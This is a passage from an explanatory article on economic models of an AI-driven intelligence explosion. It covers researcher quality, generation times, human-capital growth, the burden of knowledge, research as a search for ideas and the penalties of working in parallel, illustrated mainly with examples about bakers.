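| 10 | 68 | 6.3% | 216 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 137 | 2.0% | 900 | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 353 | 0.63% | 3,062 | 0.06% |

Growth accelerates for 68 years, until quality reaches its ceiling. After that, θ is 0, so the exponent on A is −β and growth slows. By year 137, growth is back to its original rate, though technology is a hundred times as advanced as at the start. A higher ceiling makes the acceleration longer and the peak growth rate higher, but growth still slows once quality reaches the ceiling.

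Technology may also reach a limit. In Burtsev's version, research becomes steadily harder as a field approaches the best its current methods can achieve, so β effectively rises without bound and eventually exceeds the feedback, which stays finite. A new research paradigm could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes to superhuman AI, frictions in finite systems usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before a singularity.

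Ord lists several possible limits on the quality of AI researchers. The training data may lack information about some fields, and even the best neural network or silicon chip may be far from what physics allows. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. An explosion could stop at the lowest of these limits, so it would not necessarily end in something close to omniscience.

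### More researchers, none of them better

In the combined condition, η = 1 and θ = 0 for Ord's labour explosion, because better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability.

Modelling AI research this way makes sense because efficiency is easy to define and measure, whereas intelligence is not. Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could spend part of their time making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that yielded more. Adding κθ to the condition supplies the missing term, but it doesn't fill the gap Ord describes, because it doesn't specify what q measures.

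### The choice of scale

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, argues that anyone who predicts a singularity must first specify which quantity will grow. Intelligence is hard to define as a quantity. Some researchers measure it by the tasks a system can do, while François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new ones. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart they are.

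The value of θ depends on how quality is measured, as chess shows. A player's strength can be defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of this strength, with 400 points for every tenfold increase. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly over time, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. For a hypothetical program whose rating rises from 2,000 to 2,400 when technology doubles, θ is 3.3 if quality means strength and about 0.26 if it means Elo rating.

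Some changes of scale do not affect whether the combined condition holds. Measuring quality by its square doubles θ but halves κ, so κθ stays the same. Measuring technology by its square halves β, θ and η, which leaves the comparison between the two sides unchanged.

A logarithmic scale is more troublesome, because no change in the exponents can compensate for it. The standard models combine two claims, that growth is faster than exponential and that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, and Ord uses a logarithmic scale to separate them. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), the growth rate of A keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially. But log(A) grows at a constant rate, so the same progress is only exponential on a logarithmic scale. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale.

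The test for a singularity gives the same result whether technology is measured by A or by its logarithm, because both must become infinite on the same date. The test adds up the time needed for each successive gain in A, all the way to infinity. If dA/dt is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, the total is finite and there is a singularity. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), the total is infinite, so growth speeds up forever but never reaches a singularity. The standard models use only powers of A, so any faster-than-exponential growth in them leads to a singularity.

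The assumption that quality rises as a power of technology therefore matters. If q instead rises with the logarithm of A, κ = 1 and headcount is fixed, then β = 0 gives exactly Ord's intermediate case. If β is even slightly positive, growth eventually slows, because a logarithm rises more slowly than any positive power. A θ estimated from a few years of data could be large even if θ is falling towards zero.

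Some measures also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system's reliability reaches 100%, its average time between failures is infinite. Ord compares this to the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's equations, which physicists established decades later came from his choice of coordinates. The time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, may behave similarly. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system could still be poor at others.

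### The time each cycle takes

A company has to finish, train and deploy an AI system before that system can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Continuous equations instead assume that every small improvement starts helping research immediately.

Suppose each cycle takes six months and adds A² to A, starting from 1. A then goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date. In the corresponding continuous equation, A reaches infinity after six months. Cycles of fixed length cannot produce a singularity, however much each one adds, because only a finite number of them fit into a finite time.

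A singularity requires cycles to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles of a year, half a year, a quarter and so on add up to two years, but cycles of a year, half a year, a third and so on add up to an unlimited time and produce no singularity. If the cycles shorten fast enough, the size of the improvements hardly matters, and adding 1 to A in each cycle would be enough. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the singularity would come after four.

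Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. A new method of printing chips takes decades to develop, while a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can revise the instructions and tools around it within seconds, but that improves only a small part of the process. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly puts the shortest lags in software and the longest in chip production, which needs new factories. The slower loops are also more likely to pass the threshold. Forethought's earlier note put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

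If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an explosion to have three phases. Growth first accelerates as automation shortens the cycles from human to machine speed, then continues at a fast but roughly constant exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. On this view, the singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues would in practice be a burst of very fast growth.

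### What remains of the condition

κθ + λη > β still has a use as a statement about the next improvement. While the exponents hold, it determines whether a gain in technology raises the growth rate or lowers it. The time lag doesn't change this. Burtsev expresses the condition as a ratio, which in the present notation is (κθ + λη)/β, and shows that the threshold stays at 1 whatever the length of the cycle. The lag limits the speed instead. However much effort goes into research, one cycle can multiply the effect of a small extra gain by at most about this ratio. At a ratio of 2 and a cycle of six months, the effect can double every six months and no faster.

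Meeting the condition does not establish that acceleration will last. A singularity depends on how technology feeds back at every future level, and the exponents may change as technology improves. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, for example, but would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued. Ord therefore treats a measurement above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and one below it as limited evidence against. Near the threshold, small errors in noisy data can reverse the forecast.

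Progress can also be dangerously fast below the threshold. If AI made research ten times as fast but caused no further acceleration, progress that would take human researchers a decade would take a year.

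## Rising human capital as a precedent for rising researcher quality

Since the 1960s, economists have modelled people who become steadily more capable. In several of these models, skill rises without limit, and growth continues even if the population is constant or shrinking. But none of them predicts explosive growth, because in the long run better technology does not make skill grow faster.

### Skill that grows in proportion to itself

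Hirofumi Uzawa worked out the basic model in 1965, and in 1988 Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, adapted it to explain why some countries stay richer than others. Research plays no part in Lucas's version, and technology is constant. Each worker has a stock of human capital, h, which multiplies that worker's labour, so one worker with skill h produces as much as two workers with half as much. People divide their time between working and learning, and

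growth rate of h = μ × share of time spent learning

where μ (mu) is how fast skill would grow if people did nothing but learn. The level of h does not appear on the right. A baker who has mastered a hundred techniques needs no more time to become 1% better than one who has mastered ten. If people keep spending the same share of their time on learning, skill therefore grows at a constant rate forever, and so does income.

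Lucas fitted the model to American data in which skill grew by 0.9% a year and income per person by 1.4%. The fit implied that μ was 5% and that people spent 18% of their time learning. Income grew faster than skill because Lucas also assumed that skilled workers make others more productive. In this model, more learning raises growth permanently. If people spent 48% of their time learning, income would grow by 3.7% a year. But skill can never grow faster than 5% a year, the rate it would reach if people spent all their time learning.

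The fit of Lucas's human capital model is weak evidence that skill drives growth, because he found that the older Solow model, which takes technological improvement as given, fits the same data equally well.

The equation also seems to conflict with experience, because people learn quickly when young, then slowly, then hardly at all. Lucas attributes this to finite lifetimes. A sixty-year-old baker could still learn a new technique, but would have few years left to use it. The equation can therefore hold for individuals, but it needs a further assumption to explain growth in a family's skill. If children inherited none of their parents' skill, the family's average would stay the same across generations, however hard each one studied. For skill to keep growing, each new member has to start at a level proportional to what older members have reached. Lucas therefore calls human capital accumulation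 a "social activity", unlike the accumulation of machines.

### Skill in the spread and discovery of ideas

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps gave skill a different role in 1966. Educated people, they argued, are quicker to adopt new methods. Let T be the best technology that anyone knows and A the technology in actual use. Then

growth rate of A = Φ(h) × (T − A) / A

where Φ(h) (phi of h) rises with skill. The wider the gap between best practice and common practice, the faster people catch up, and skilled people close it faster.

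Suppose the best available technology, T, grows by 2% a year and Φ is 0.04. The technology in use settles at two thirds of T and grows at the same rate. If education doubles Φ, the technology in use rises to four fifths of T, which makes the country 20% more advanced than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 2%. Even perfect adopters could only reach T, which is 50% above the country's original path. In this model, better-educated people can raise growth permanently only if they also make T grow faster.

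In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the research input is human capital rather than the number of researchers, so the growth rate of technology is δ × h × N, where δ is research productivity, h is skill per researcher and N is the number of researchers. Romer kept total human capital fixed, which makes growth constant. If skill instead grew by 0.9% a year, as in Lucas's data, and the number of researchers stayed fixed, the growth rate of technology would double every 77 years. Growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite at a finite date, because skill itself grows only exponentially. Growth was steady in the twentieth century even though schooling expanded enormously, which counts against Romer's model with rising skill, as it does against the model with a growing number of researchers.

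### Fewer children, more schooling

In 1998, Lutz Arnold combined rising skill with ideas that get harder to find by joining Uzawa's equation for skill to an idea production function with a positive β. In this model, technology can keep growing even if the number of researchers stays constant. If only skill rises, technology grows κ/β times as fast as skill. Carl-Johan Dalgaard and Claus Thustrup Kreiner argued in 2001 that population growth is neither necessary for long-run growth nor helpful to it. A society has to educate each additional person separately, even though everyone can share the same ideas.

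These models show that quality can replace numbers as the source of growth. *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth* (Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz, 2012) seeks to explain why it did. It starts from a change in the historical pattern that Kremer described. In the seven largest rich economies, population growth and productivity growth rose together until about 1920. Productivity growth then kept rising until the 1970s, while population growth fell. Average schooling in these countries rose from about half a year in 1860 to four years in 1920 and twelve in 2000.

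In their model, parents care about how many children they have and how well educated those children are. When wages are low, parents pay for no schooling, and children pick up basic skills by watching adults. Above a certain income, schooling becomes worth paying for, and parents start to have fewer children and spend more on each.

When couples have fewer children, skill per person can rise by more than enough to make up for the smaller number of people, because children take time as well as money. In the calibration, each child takes up 8.8% of one parent's time. When fertility falls from 3.8 children per couple to 1.78, parents have about 11% more time for paid work, and they spend part of the extra income on education.

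The research equation gives quality a further advantage over numbers. Strulik and colleagues apply the parallelization penalty to the number of workers but not to their skill, since one person won't have the same idea twice. In the notation used here, κ is 1, and their calibration sets λ at 0.2 and β at 0.7. Doubling everyone's skill therefore increases discovery as much as multiplying the number of workers by 32.

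This choice has a large effect on the long-run forecast. Skill eventually grows by 0.3% a year, while fertility of 1.78 shrinks the population by about 0.4% a year. Total human capital, which is skill multiplied by population, therefore falls slowly. Technology still grows by about 0.3% a year, because the shrinking population counts for only a fifth as much as the rising skill. If the penalty applied to both, growth would gradually fall to zero.

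The evidence for the trade-off is suggestive but not strong. Across 67 countries from 1940 to 2000, labour-force growth one percentage point faster was associated with productivity growth 0.9 points slower. The authors acknowledge that causation could run the other way, because rising productivity may lead people to have fewer children. Countries also use each other's ideas, so comparisons between them are weak evidence of how the world's population affects the world's technology. The calibrated model matches the timing of the fertility decline but predicts productivity growth about twice as fast as observed.

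Its policy implications are still the opposite of those of Jones's formula, in which faster population growth always means faster long-run growth in technology. In one simulation, parents come to want more children and fertility rises to 2.5. Growth in skill and productivity then falls to almost zero.

### Why growth stays steady

Skill improves technology in all of these models, but in Uzawa's equation skill grows at a rate set by μ and the time people spend learning, regardless of the level of technology, A. The equation therefore lacks the feedback loop between skill and technology that could produce explosive growth.

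Historical trends can give a misleading estimate of the quality feedback, θ. In models like Arnold's, the true feedback is zero, because skill would have grown just as fast if technology had stood still. But with a constant population, technology in these models grows κ/β times as fast as skill. Dividing the growth rate of skill by that of technology would therefore give a θ of β/κ, exactly the explosion threshold for a fixed number of researchers.

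Steady growth also requires the amount of skill added each year to be exactly proportional to existing skill. Lucas first wrote the equation with an exponent on skill, h, and showed that if the exponent is below 1, the growth rate of skill must eventually fall to zero, however much time people spend learning. In the table's example, skill starts at 1 and grows by 1% in the first year, with learning time held constant.

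| Exponent on skill | Skill after 100 years | Skill after 500 years | Skill after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |

After a century, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, but in the long run growth fades in one, stays constant in another and explodes in the third. Historical data on schooling can support linear accumulation as an approximation for the past century, but cannot show that it will last.

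Lucas acknowledged choosing the exponent for its results. With diminishing returns, he wrote, human capital could not replace technology as the engine of growth. He made a similar choice for learning on the job. People improve quickly at making any one product and then stop improving, but his linear equation represents an economy that keeps introducing new products, with workers carrying over some of their old skill to each one.

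In the model by Strulik and colleagues, linearity depends on teachers' wages. Better technology raises wages throughout the economy, so parents can spend more on schooling, but an hour of teaching also costs more. The two effects cancel, and each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. In effect, the model assumes that technology raises teachers' wages without making them better at teaching. Strulik and colleagues note that without the adjustment for teachers' wages, skill would grow "hyper-exponentially".

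The paper suggests relaxing this assumption, since computers and the internet may improve education. In its model, if the efficiency of schooling rose as any positive power of technology, however small, each generation would gain more than the one before, and growth would speed up indefinitely instead of staying steady. It would not become infinite at a finite date, because a generation takes 30 years. Other models can combine the exponents differently, but steady growth with a constant population always requires them to balance exactly.

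Strulik and colleagues find endless growth in skill easier to imagine than endless growth in population, because skill, unlike people, takes up no space. As an example of rising skill, they compare the value of a medical degree today with its value a hundred years ago. But a modern doctor is more useful largely because medical knowledge has grown, and the stock of knowledge, A, already includes that growth. Doctors may have improved much less if we hold existing knowledge fixed.

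### How much schooling added to American growth

Charles Jones avoids unlimited skill by tying it to years of schooling:

h = e^(ψ × years of schooling)

Jones set ψ (psi) at 0.07, in line with studies of wages, so each extra year of schooling makes a worker about 7% more productive. Between 1950 and 1993, the average American adult's schooling rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. Output per hour grew by 2% a year, which Jones divided as follows.

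| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 49% |
| A larger workforce | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and shifts of labour | 0.08 | 3% |

The research figures cover France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, because Jones assumes that Americans use ideas from all five. The share of these countries' workers doing research more than quadrupled. To estimate how much growth this produced, Jones chose the value of λ/β, the returns to research, that makes the sources of growth add up exactly to the total. That value is 0.27, which is within the range he estimated separately from trends in research and productivity.

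The 32% for education measures the effect of schooling on the people who produce goods and services, since Jones held the quality of researchers constant. If researchers had instead improved as fast as everyone else, by 0.63% a year, and higher quality has the same effect as more researchers, refitting the same accounts gives an r of 0.24. Better researchers then add about 0.15 percentage points a year, or 7% of growth. A larger κ would increase that share. Even so, growing numbers would probably account for most of the increase in research input, because the number of researchers rose by 4.8% a year.

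Neither schooling nor the share of workers doing research can rise forever, so in the long run only a growing workforce can sustain growth in income per person. If the workforce kept growing at the rate of the period Jones studied, income per person would grow 0.3% a year.

Schooling reaches its limit sooner than the formula suggests, because years of study are also years without work. Suppose a person divides the sixty years from age five to sixty-five between study and work. If every year of schooling raised productivity by 7%, they would produce the most over a lifetime by studying until about fifty-one and working for fourteen years. Their total output would be about three times that of someone with 12.5 years of schooling. This estimate is generous, since the fortieth year of study would hardly add as much as the tenth, and the gain could happen only once.

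Research has more room to grow, since less than 1% of the workforce in these countries worked in research in 1993, by the official definition. Jones also points to an earlier change in the source of growth. Rising investment in machinery drove much of American growth in the nineteenth century, and when that investment levelled off, schooling and research took over. Another source of growth could replace them in the same way.

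### The burden of knowledge

So far, technology has either left skill unchanged or improved it, but it could also make researchers worse. Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but both reduce what one person can achieve alone.

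Suppose a baker's career lasts 45 years, mastering the trade takes 5 of them, and training time grows in proportion to knowledge. When knowledge doubles, training takes 10 years and leaves 35 for research instead of 40. A second doubling leaves 25 years, and a third leaves 5. If we count output over a whole career, θ is about −0.2 for the first doubling and −2.3 for the third.

Specialization prevents this collapse. When there is eight times as much to know, each of eight bakers can master an eighth of it in 5 years. They all keep their 40 years of research, but a project that draws on the whole trade now needs eight people instead of one.

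Benjamin Jones found this pattern in a large dataset of inventors. Later inventors were older when they made their first invention, specialized more and worked in larger teams. Specialization and teamwork were also greater in fields with more knowledge to master. Surprisingly, age at first invention varied little between fields, which suggests that inventors in fields with more to learn adjust mainly by learning a narrower area.

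The same trend appears among the most eminent researchers. *Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. They did not make up for this by being more productive after early middle age. If a career that once ran from 23 to 65 now starts at 31, it is 19% shorter. If technology became four times as advanced over that century, shorter careers alone would give a θ of about −0.15, and a more negative one if people have their best ideas when young.

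Longer training and narrower expertise enter the equations in different places. Longer training mostly reduces the number of researchers at work, since students don't count as researchers, so a strict measure of quality would leave out most of its effect. Narrower expertise reduces what each working researcher can do, so it belongs in q. Any β estimated from headcounts, such as the 3.1 for the US economy, already includes the effect of narrower expertise, so subtracting it again as a negative θ would count it twice.

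Lucas's model of families depends on the assumption that children start with skill in proportion to what their elders know, so the next 1% of skill always takes the same effort. The burden of knowledge contradicts this assumption because, in Benjamin Jones's account, children start from nothing and each generation has more to learn. Good textbooks can shorten the learning, and a new theory sometimes makes old material unnecessary, but the rising age at first invention suggests that neither has kept up with the growth of knowledge.

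### Skill that can be copied

Software could avoid both limits. A trained AI system is a file, and a copy of it starts with everything the original learned. In the bakers' example, after three doublings of knowledge, a thousand people would spend a total of 40,000 years in training and 5,000 doing research. With copying, one system does the 40 years' worth of learning, and a thousand copies can then spend all their time on research. Skill becomes nonrival, like a recipe, so the amount of training needed no longer depends on the number of researchers.

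Copying also removes the conflict between learning and working. Lucas's workers stop producing while they study, so their skill cannot grow faster than μ. An AI company can keep one generation of systems working while it trains the next, although training and working must share the same computers.

A fixed lifespan limits how much one person can learn. In the bakers' example, training would take 80 years after a fourth doubling, so no human could master the whole trade. Software has no retirement age, and its developers can add to what an existing system knows instead of starting over, as humans must with each newborn. Developers often do train new systems from scratch, but they can use more computing power to keep the training short.

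These differences would keep skill from being lost, but they wouldn't make it compound. Copying a system doesn't make it better. If each improvement is harder than the last and technology gives no help, quality grows ever more slowly, as it does in Lucas's equation with an exponent below 1. For quality to compound, better technology must also make the next system easier to improve, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of both training and research. The teachers in Strulik and colleagues' model get no such help, whereas AI researchers would be working directly on the methods that train their successors.

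## More attempts or better attempts: research as a search

The quality exponent, κ, has so far been an assumption. Economists can derive it by treating research as a search, in which people try ideas, learn how good each one is and keep the best. Adding researchers increases the number of attempts, while better researchers come up with better ideas or choose more wisely which ones to test. The number of extra attempts a better researcher is worth then depends on how rare very good ideas are.

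### Keeping the best idea

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) presents the best-known model of this kind. It explains how American research employment could rise sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and producers use only the best technique found so far.

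Suppose a bakery has tested K recipes in random order. The chance that the latest is the best so far is 1/K. After 1,000 tests, the bakery needs another 1,000 to have an even chance of finding a better recipe, and after a million it needs another million. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) shows that a similar rule holds for almost any distribution of ideas.

The size of each improvement does depend on the distribution. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994) proved that only a Pareto distribution keeps the average percentage improvement the same for every new record, however good the old record was. In a Pareto distribution, the share of ideas better than x is proportional to x^(−τ), where τ (tau) measures how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises. If τ is 3.1, ideas twice as good are 8.6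 times as rare.

Now let researcher quality, q, multiply the productivity of every idea a researcher draws. A draw beats the current technology with a probability proportional to (q/A)^τ, and each success raises A by the same percentage on average, so

growth rate of A = δ × N × q^τ × A^(−τ)

This is the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and both β and κ equal to τ. The rarity of good ideas makes progress harder as technology advances and makes better researchers more valuable. If τ is 3.1, the value of β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, a researcher whose ideas are 10% better is worth 1.34 ordinary researchers, and one whose ideas are twice as good is worth 8.6.

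κ is this high because q measures how good a researcher's ideas are. A researcher who tests twice as many ordinary recipes is worth only two ordinary researchers.

The value of τ is uncertain. Kortum notes that studies relating productivity to past research generally imply a τ above 10, which would make a researcher with 10% better ideas worth at least 2.6 ordinary ones. But with τ that high, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth in his model, whereas research accounts for all of it in Bloom and colleagues' method.

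### When the exchange rate is not fixed

With a Pareto tail, a 10% better distribution is worth the same multiple of draws whether the bakery has tested a thousand recipes or a billion. Many familiar distributions, such as the exponential, have thinner tails. In an exponential distribution, if one recipe in ten adds at least 10 loaves, one in a hundred adds at least 20 and one in a thousand at least 30. The best of K draws is about q × ln K. Every tenfold increase in draws adds the same 10 loaves to the best draw, which is a shrinking percentage of its size.

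Matching a 10% better distribution means raising ln K by 10%, which takes K^0.1 times as many draws. The illustrative figures below are calculated from these formulas, not estimated from data. The last column uses a normal distribution in which the average idea is worth nothing, stretched by 10%.

| Draws so far | Multiple of draws that matches a 10% better distribution: Pareto tail, τ = 3.1 | Exponential tail | Normal distribution |
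|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 1.3 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 1 billion | 1.3 | 7.9 | 48 |

With a thin tail, no single κ describes the exchange rate, because a better researcher can replace a larger number of ordinary ones in a field that people have already searched thoroughly. Adding researchers also cannot sustain growth when the tail is thin. If the number of researchers grows exponentially and each makes a fixed number of draws a year, the best idea improves by the same absolute amount each year, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

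The choice of units matters here too. If better bakers add two loaves to every recipe instead of 10%, their advantage in the exponential case is equivalent to 1.6 times as many draws at any scale. The multiple in the table rises because 10% of a better record is more loaves.

### Choosing which ideas to test

A researcher can also be better by wasting fewer tests. Suppose a baker can rule out nine recipes in ten at a glance and never discards a good one. Each of this baker's tests is worth ten random ones. This holds for any distribution and at any stage of the search, so this kind of quality works exactly like extra headcount. If the baker also discards half of the best recipes by mistake, each test is worth five random ones.

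*AIM* (2026), a paper on automated research, gives a formula for a search among a limited number of directions. If 10 of 1,000 directions are close to the best, testing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only five are, the formula gives 600 tests for the same chance. A researcher who could rule out half the directions in advance, without losing any of the good ones, would need half as many tests.

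Such judgement is part of research taste, but even a perfect judge of a thousand recipes can only pick the best of the thousand. Finding a better one requires more recipes to choose from, or better ones.

Better researchers may even make fewer attempts. *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026) models a discovery as a match between an idea and a method the researcher has mastered. Edison had the idea of a safe, durable light and ran 6,000 trials to find a method, while Theodore Maiman invented the laser before anyone knew what to use it for. In the model, researchers with more ability or funding always master more methods, but some explore fewer ideas. Counting the ideas tried would then understate those researchers' productivity.

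### More people, more geniuses

An old argument holds that greater numbers lead to higher quality. The economist William Petty wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Julian Simon quotes him in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, which argues that the main economic benefit of a larger population is the knowledge the extra people add. Kuznets (1967), in *Population and Economic Growth*, also reasoned that a larger population has more creators of new knowledge, though he warned that rapid population growth could hold back poor countries.

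A larger population contains more people above any given level of ability. *More People Mean More Genius Innovators* (Pooley, 2025) treats Leonardo da Vinci as the ablest of the 450 million people alive in his time. If ability follows the normal curve of IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, one person in 450 million has an IQ of about 188 or higher. Today's population of eight billion is about 18 times as large, so it should contain about 18 such people.

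The ablest person improves far more slowly. This table extends the same calculation to Petty's two populations and to the present one.

| Population | IQ that one person in the population would be expected to exceed |
|---|---|
| 400 | 142 |
| 4 million | 175 |
| 450 million | 188 |
| 8 billion | 195 |

Multiplying the population by 18 since Leonardo's day raised the highest expected IQ by about 7 points, from 188 to 195. Doubling the population again would add less than two points. These scores are extrapolations, since no test can distinguish an IQ of 188 from one of 195, and the shape of the IQ distribution so far from the average is an assumption.

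A few points could matter a great deal if output rises steeply with ability, as the very unequal output of scientists might suggest. If every 15 points doubled a researcher's output, the most able person among eight billion would produce about 38% more than the most able among 450 million. If every 15 points multiplied output by ten, that person would produce nearly three times as much. Both gains are small compared with an eighteenfold increase in numbers.

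The argument is therefore mostly about numbers. If progress depends on how many people pass some level of ability, that count rises in proportion to population, and N in the idea production function already includes it. Population growth hardly helps if progress depends instead on how good the single best researcher is.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the count rises in proportion. The economist Herman Daly, in a review that Econlib quotes, objected that genius depends on upbringing as well as birth. This means extra people need schooling and opportunity before they add to the count, but it doesn't refute the argument. Simon agreed, and blamed poverty and a lack of economic freedom for the modest output of new knowledge in China and India. He also put little weight on genius, since many improvements come from ordinary people, such as a taxi dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy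 ten cabs.

According to Kremer, Kuznets suggested that numbers can also raise quality because people in larger populations learn more from each other and specialize more. He pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities as a sign of this. Each researcher would then become more productive as the population grows, even if innate ability stays the same. In the idea production function, this would raise λ, possibly above 1.

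### What patents suggest about the tail

With a Pareto tail, each record-setting idea improves on the previous record by the same percentage on average, so a constant number of such ideas each year produces steady growth. With a thin tail, these percentage improvements shrink, so steady growth needs more record-setting ideas every year.

Kortum's evidence supported a constant flow. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise in patenting would have made economic growth eight times as fast, which did not happen. Kortum left out foreign inventors' patents because they mostly result from research done elsewhere. Jones prefers to include them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they were invented.

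Patent counts may not be comparable over time, because American patent law changed in the 1980s. But patenting grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, became more than 20 times as common over the twentieth century. Their frequency changed little from 1950 to 1980 and then rose eightfold. Academic publications have grown by 3 to 4% a year since 1970.

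Together, these counts fit a thin tail better, though none of them directly measures how good the ideas are. An early study did fit a Pareto distribution to the value of patents, but as Kortum points out, it measured what patents were worth to their owners, while the model concerns their value to society.

The thin tail also implies that the best idea and the runner-up become ever closer in percentage terms, so differences in productivity between firms, and the profit margins that depend on them, should shrink towards zero. Jones acknowledges that this doesn't match the facts and concludes that those differences need another explanation.

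### Ideas that build on one another

So far, researchers have drawn from the same distribution regardless of how much they already know. *Innovation as a search process*, a note on Kortum's model, argues that researchers learn from the state of the art and direct their search towards more advanced techniques. It therefore assumes that the whole distribution improves in proportion to the technology in use. The chance of beating the current best then stays the same, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth.

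In the notation used here, the quality feedback, θ, is 1 in that version, which is the explosion threshold for a fixed number of researchers. Since κ equals β in this model, κθ exceeds β whenever θ exceeds 1, no matter how rare good ideas are. If the number of researchers also rises in proportion to technology and τ is 3.1, any θ above about 0.68 is enough. That is much lower than the 2.1 needed when κ is 1, but a given value of θ is more demanding here, because θ is now the percentage by which a 1% rise in technology improves the ideas that researchers draw.

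Jones keeps the distribution fixed and lets old ideas become ingredients of new ones. A recipe can include or omit each ingredient, so 10 ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes and 20 make more than a million. With an exponential tail, the productivity of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is itself proportional to the number of ingredients. Doubling the ingredients therefore doubles the productivity of the best recipe.

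This makes the rate at which quality substitutes for numbers constant again. A 10% better distribution is now worth 10% more ingredients at any scale, instead of two or four times as many draws. With a normal distribution, it is worth about 21% more ingredients. If researchers add ingredients at a steadily growing rate, technology also grows steadily, so adding researchers can sustain growth even when the tail is thin.

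The number of researchers still has to keep growing, as in Jones's earlier formula, and the result holds only for tails of intermediate thickness. If the tail is much thinner than an exponential, productivity rises by a constant amount each year even when the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so the growth rate falls toward zero. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, the growth rate rises without limit.

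Patents offer some support for the idea of recombination. Jones cites research that found new combinations of older technologies in half of American patents from the 1800s and in more than three quarters of recent ones. Songyuan Teng, however, raises the possibility that recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress.

Someone still has to evaluate all these recipes, and a baker who adds a twenty-first ingredient creates another million combinations. Martin Weitzman, who modelled growth through recombination in 1998, concluded that people's limited capacity to process ideas would limit growth. Jones replies that researchers can immediately dismiss most combinations, such as chicken ice cream, and that chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of possible lines. He adds that the number of truly new ideas per researcher need not rise. However,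 recipes that share ingredients may have similar results, so a million of them could amount to far fewer independent draws.

More researchers can therefore sustain growth in this model only if each one's ability to sort good combinations from bad keeps up with the rapidly growing number of possible combinations. If each researcher can evaluate only a fixed number of recipes a year, the number of draws grows no faster than total research effort. With a thin tail, each further gain of a given percentage in technology again requires multiplying the total number of draws by a larger factor.

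## Whether the penalty for working in parallel applies to smarter researchers

The parallelization penalty, λ, combines several problems into a single exponent. Bakers duplicate one another's tests, spend time sharing findings, queue for the oven, and have to wait for one loaf to come out before they know what to change in the next. Each problem makes the hundredth baker less useful than the first, but a better baker runs into only some of them.

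### Why extra researchers add less

Better researchers can duplicate one another's work too. Suppose a hundred bakers each pick one of 1,000 untested recipes at random, and 50 of the recipes are good. They test about 95 different recipes, of which about five are good. Now suppose every baker can recognize the good recipes and picks one of those at random. Each baker's chance of testing a good recipe rises twentyfold, from 5% to 100%. But with a hundred bakers choosing from the same 50 recipes, many pick the same one, and they test only about 43 different recipes. The number of good recipes tested therefore rises about ninefold instead of twentyfold. Twenty times as many ordinary bakers, picking at random from all 1,000 recipes, would also test about 43 good ones.

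Better judgement about a shared list is therefore worth about as much as more bakers, and duplication reduces the value of both. The bakers can avoid duplication by dividing the list among themselves, or by thinking of recipes that nobody else would. Working faster doesn't cause duplication.

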